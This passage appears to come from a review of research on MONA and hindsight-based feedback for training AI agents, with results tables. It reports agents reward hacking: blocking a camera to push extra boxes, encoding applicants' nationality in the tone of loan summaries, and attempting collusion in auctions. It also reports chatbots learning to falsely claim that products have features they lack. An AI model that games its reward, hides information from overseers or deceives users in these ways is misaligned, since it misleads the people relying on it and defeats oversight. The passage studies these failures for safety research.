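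The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per move. The designers want it to push in one box, and the attempt ends when the camera sees a box go in. But if the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push both boxes into the hole and earn twice as much. The approval came from the value of each position for a policy that pushes in a single box. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from data that Farquhar and colleagues released for a version with a neural network.

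| Experiment | Training | Reward earned | True performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests, then code | Ordinary | Higher | Worse on held-out tests |
| | MONA | Lower | Better on held-out tests |
| Loan decisions | Ordinary | Above the limit for fair decisions | Decisions depend on nationality |
| | MONA | Close to that limit | Decisions don't depend on nationality |
| Camera Dropbox | Ordinary | Usually two boxes | Intended behaviour in 7.7% of attempts, hacking in 91.5% |
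| | MONA | Almost always one box | Intended behaviour in 99.9%, hacking in 0% |

The researchers also used the grid to vary how far ahead the agent looked and how accurate the approval was. With perfect approval, looking one step ahead produced the intended behaviour, and longer horizons produced the hack. When they added random errors to the approval, agents that looked only one step ahead failed more often, and a longer horizon was needed to do well. Even with large errors, some horizon still gave good performance without hacking. But a developer would need to recognise hacking to find that horizon, and MONA is meant for cases where nobody can recognise it.

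A fourth environment showed no such contrast. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, where they could have earned more by agreeing who would win each one. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the agents tried several ways of colluding, including opening bids that signalled how much an agent could pay, but they ended up bidding as competitively as they did under MONA. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of training two agents over long attempts. So ordinary training doesn't always learn a multi-step hack, even a profitable one, and the three environments where it did were short or simple enough to make the hack easy to find.

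### Approval that depends on what happened next

The obvious way to improve an overseer's forecasts is to continue the attempt and see what happens. Math-Shepherd and later methods label the steps of a mathematical solution this way, but Farquhar and colleagues explicitly rule it out. They tested it on the loan task by giving each summary to a fixed copy of the model, letting the copy decide, and using the decision's score as the approval for the summary.

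The hacking came back, even though the agent still learned myopically and had no future self to signal to, because the copy never changed. The copy responded to the tone of a summary, so the agent learned to make summaries of English applicants sound worse. The approval accurately measured how well a summary would score, so it rewarded this hidden code for raising the score.

Farquhar and colleagues arrange the possible sources of approval in rough order of safety, from the most to the least safe.

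| How the overseer arrives at the approval | What it can reward |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether the step would help the overseer to finish the task | Only steps that fit a plan the overseer could carry out |
| Predicts how useful the step will be to the agent | Steps whose use the overseer can see |
| Asks a better forecaster, such as a prediction market | Also hacks that the forecaster notices but doesn't report |
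| Finishes the task, really or in simulation, and uses the result | Also hacks that the overseer might complete unknowingly |
| Lets the agent finish in a simulator | Any hack that works in the simulator |
| Lets the agent finish in the real environment | Everything that ordinary reinforcement learning rewards |

The three main experiments used predictions of how useful a step would be. A prediction market could forecast the loan decisions more accurately, but its traders profit from predicting the score correctly. If they noticed that the tone of a summary revealed nationality, they would bet on a high score without telling anyone why, and the overseer would approve this code without knowing it was there.

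Heath examined whether MONA still works in Camera Dropbox when a trained model replaces the exact approval. One classifier learned to predict from a position and a move whether the attempt would show the intended behaviour, and another predicted whether it would show hacking. The approval was the first probability minus the second. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it showed the intended behaviour in only 11.9% of attempts, compared with 99.9% under exact approval.

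The absence of hacking is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that can hardly push a box into a hole has little opportunity to cheat. Heath ran most settings only once and trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. Longer training might have produced either the intended behaviour or the hack. The design also gives the overseer an advantage that MONA doesn't assume, because training a classifier to recognise hacking requires someone who can already label it. A developer with those labels could penalise hacking directly.

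Heath didn't test approval based on sampled outcomes and leaves it for future work, so the loan task remains the direct evidence that such approval restores hacking. It is a single two-step task, and the researchers built the bias into its data, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how often to expect it.

### Good steps that the overseer cannot recognise

MONA withholds credit from plans that the overseer doesn't understand, whether they are harmful or good. The standard example of a good one is Move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and the champion Lee Sedol. Top players at first thought the move was a blunder and understood how good it was only after the game. An overseer who rated moves in advance would have rated it low. Farquhar and colleagues accept that such a move would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA. The restriction would also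 have had no benefit in Go, because Go has a perfect outcome measure.

Byrnes expects this training to greatly reduce the performance of advanced systems, even if it leaves weaker ones unaffected or improves them. His main reason is that the agent is rewarded only for how its next proposal looks. Unlike a lazy employee, who knows that a failed project will come up at the next review, the agent has no incentive to avoid later failure, so the auditor must supply whatever keeps the project moving.

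In his example, an AI designing an aeroplane proposes asking a supplier at what temperature it tempers its steel bolts. This may be the right question, but an auditor who hasn't followed the design can't tell. The auditor must rate this proposal above a thousand or a million others that sound just as reasonable and achieve nothing. Suppose the one useful proposal deserves one more point than each of 999 useless ones, and the auditor's ratings have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one point. The useful proposal would then get the highest rating less than 2% of the time. If the auditor made the same errors on every occasion, more training wouldn't help.

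Byrnes thinks that rewarding steps by an overseer's forecast will work worst for steps that gather information, because much of what makes them useful is known only to whoever is doing the work. This seems right for the question about bolts but too pessimistic for routine checks. An overseer can approve a diagnostic test without predicting its result if they know that such results usually help. In the exclusive-or task, an overseer who sees that two tools reveal two relevant bits can approve the first call without knowing either bit. The problem remains for information whose use depends on details of the work that the overseer hasn't seen.

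Farquhar and colleagues reply that judging a plan is usually easier than inventing one, so an agent can exceed its overseers if they recognise good steps they wouldn't have thought of. They also suggest that the agent could explain its proposal before the overseer rates it. This would help with the bolts, but they warn that explanations also make single-step hacking more likely. Finally, overseers can spend far more effort on a rating during training than they could while the system is in use, and they suggest using tournaments, prediction markets and whole research projects. An audit on that scale could nearly repeat the agent's work, and Byrnes doubts that it would be practical.

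A developer can also let the agent optimise the true rewards for the next $M$ steps and rely on approval only for what comes after. This usually improves performance and allows hacks of that length, though neither effect is guaranteed. In one small decision problem the researchers constructed, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

The size of a step matters for the same reason. If a step is a whole day of work, a hack can fit inside it and MONA offers no protection. If a step is a single keystroke, the overseer can hardly tell what it is for. Farquhar and colleagues recommend the largest step that an overseer can evaluate accurately, as long as no single step could do unacceptable damage. Even in their two-step coding task, the agent could have written a program that recognised each test input and returned the expected output. Because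 this hack would take only one step, a developer would need some other way to catch it.

MONA's creators expect it to be most useful where outcome measures are flawed and developers doubt they can catch every unsafe step. In January 2025, they thought it was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and recommended improving monitoring first. They made an exception for safety properties where even rare, disguised violations would be unacceptable, because training against an imperfect monitor can reinforce the violations it misses.

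Ought had already acknowledged a commercial difficulty, which is that a developer can almost always improve a system's score on any measure by training the whole system on it. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained end to end replaced those built from separate, understandable components. Process supervision may therefore need rules or strong safety concerns to remain in use where outcome data are easy to obtain. It is more likely to last on tasks such as long-range policy, where there are no outcome data to train on.

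### Ratings before and after the consequences

MONA depends on how well overseers foresee consequences. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) provide evidence that people who rate a chatbot's advice can be bad at foreseeing them. They compared reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a rater judges a conversation as soon as it ends, with their own method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, which first shows the rater a simulated consequence.

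The main setting was an online shop. A customer needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and has three products to choose from. The chatbot can see the features of all three, but the customer has to ask. Liang and colleagues scored the real benefit as 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the product lacked the required feature. A suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid. For example, if two of the televisions have 8K resolution and cost $1,438 and $1,860, the cheaper one scores 1 and the more expensive one 0.77.

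They use two expected values to describe the difference between the two kinds of rating. Let $s$ be the true state of the world, such as the television's resolution, and $z$ the customer's state of mind after the conversation. Let $U(s,z)$ be the benefit of what the customer then does.

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim b(\cdot\mid z)}\big[U(s,z)\big], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim P^W}\big[U(s,z)\big]$$

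In the foresight value, $b$ is the customer's belief, which the chatbot can change by lying. If the chatbot persuades the customer that a $1,010 television almost certainly has 8K resolution, that television looks like the cheapest suitable choice and the expected benefit is close to 1. In the hindsight value, $P^W$ comes from a separate simulation that doesn't depend on what the chatbot said. If the simulated television turns out to lack 8K resolution, the benefit is −1. The chatbot's words affect this rating through what the customer decides to buy, and a false belief about the product no longer raises the rating.

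Liang and colleagues used a large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, to play the customers, simulate the consequences and rate conversations for training. It chose the better of two conversations, either immediately or with information about whether the purchase met the customer's requirement. They then trained smaller models on about 10,000 of these comparisons, using two methods. PPO first trains a reward model on the comparisons and then uses it to train the chatbot, while DPO trains the chatbot on the comparisons directly. The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

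| Training | Feedback | Satisfaction | Real benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After simulated consequences | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | The same, simulated by the smaller model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After simulated consequences | 0.35 | 0.18 |

With immediate feedback and PPO, the simulated customers were almost perfectly satisfied, but at least 71% of them must have bought something that lacked the feature they needed, since only such a purchase scores below zero. Satisfaction rose during training while the real benefit fell, as the chatbot learned to say that products had features they didn't have. With hindsight feedback, satisfaction was much lower but the advice was better. Even when the chatbot's own smaller model simulated the consequences, they were accurate enough to make the average benefit positive.

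The researchers then tested two trained versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people, who each worked through one of ten shopping scenarios. Participants could ask about the feature and the price, and received answers the chatbot had generated in advance. They decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Participants rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

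| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating at once | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the consequences | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally at the time of the conversation, although one gave far worse advice. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, participants' first ratings did not correlate significantly with the real benefit. The purchases were imaginary and the scenarios few, but the gap in benefit is large and very unlikely to be due to chance. In a separate check, the language model's preferences matched the majority of human raters in all ten training scenarios tested, so the simulated ratings used in training were probably a fair substitute for human ones.

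This is a harder test of foresight than MONA's overseers need to face, because the participants could learn about the products only from the chatbot they were rating. An overseer with the product list would have caught the false claim about 8K resolution immediately. Hindsight mostly supplied a fact that was already available, so the result supports giving overseers independent information at least as much as it supports waiting for outcomes.

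In response to the study, Farquhar and colleagues classify flattering or misleading a rater within one response as single-step reward hacking, which MONA was never meant to prevent. They would still have overseers rate each response by its predicted consequences, but would help them check it by other means. Unaided raters in the human study noticed almost no difference, so overseers would need a lot of help.

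The two papers seem to reach opposite conclusions about outcomes, but their experiments have much the same structure. In the shop, the chatbot writes a recommendation, a simulated customer acts on it, and the result determines the rating. In the loan task with outcome-based approval, the agent writes a summary for a fixed model to act on, and the result determines the approval. Hindsight helped in the shop because the result measured what the customer wanted, but it did harm in the loan task because the score favoured decisions based on nationality and the agent found a way to produce them.

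Hindsight also has to extend far enough. Liang and colleagues prove that, if the rater sees the first $N$ steps of the consequences, the later steps can change the comparison between two policies by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest possible rewards for a step. With a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is about 3.1 after ten steps and 0.05 after fifty. The guarantee becomes useful only when the rater has seen most of what matters, and it assumes that the rater sees the consequences as they are. Hindsight of the kind used in the shop ends when the customer learns whether the television has 8K resolution. A chatbot trained on it would have no reason to avoid a television that breaks a month later. If cheap televisions with hidden defects earned better ratings than sound but expensive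 ones, it would learn to recommend the defective ones.
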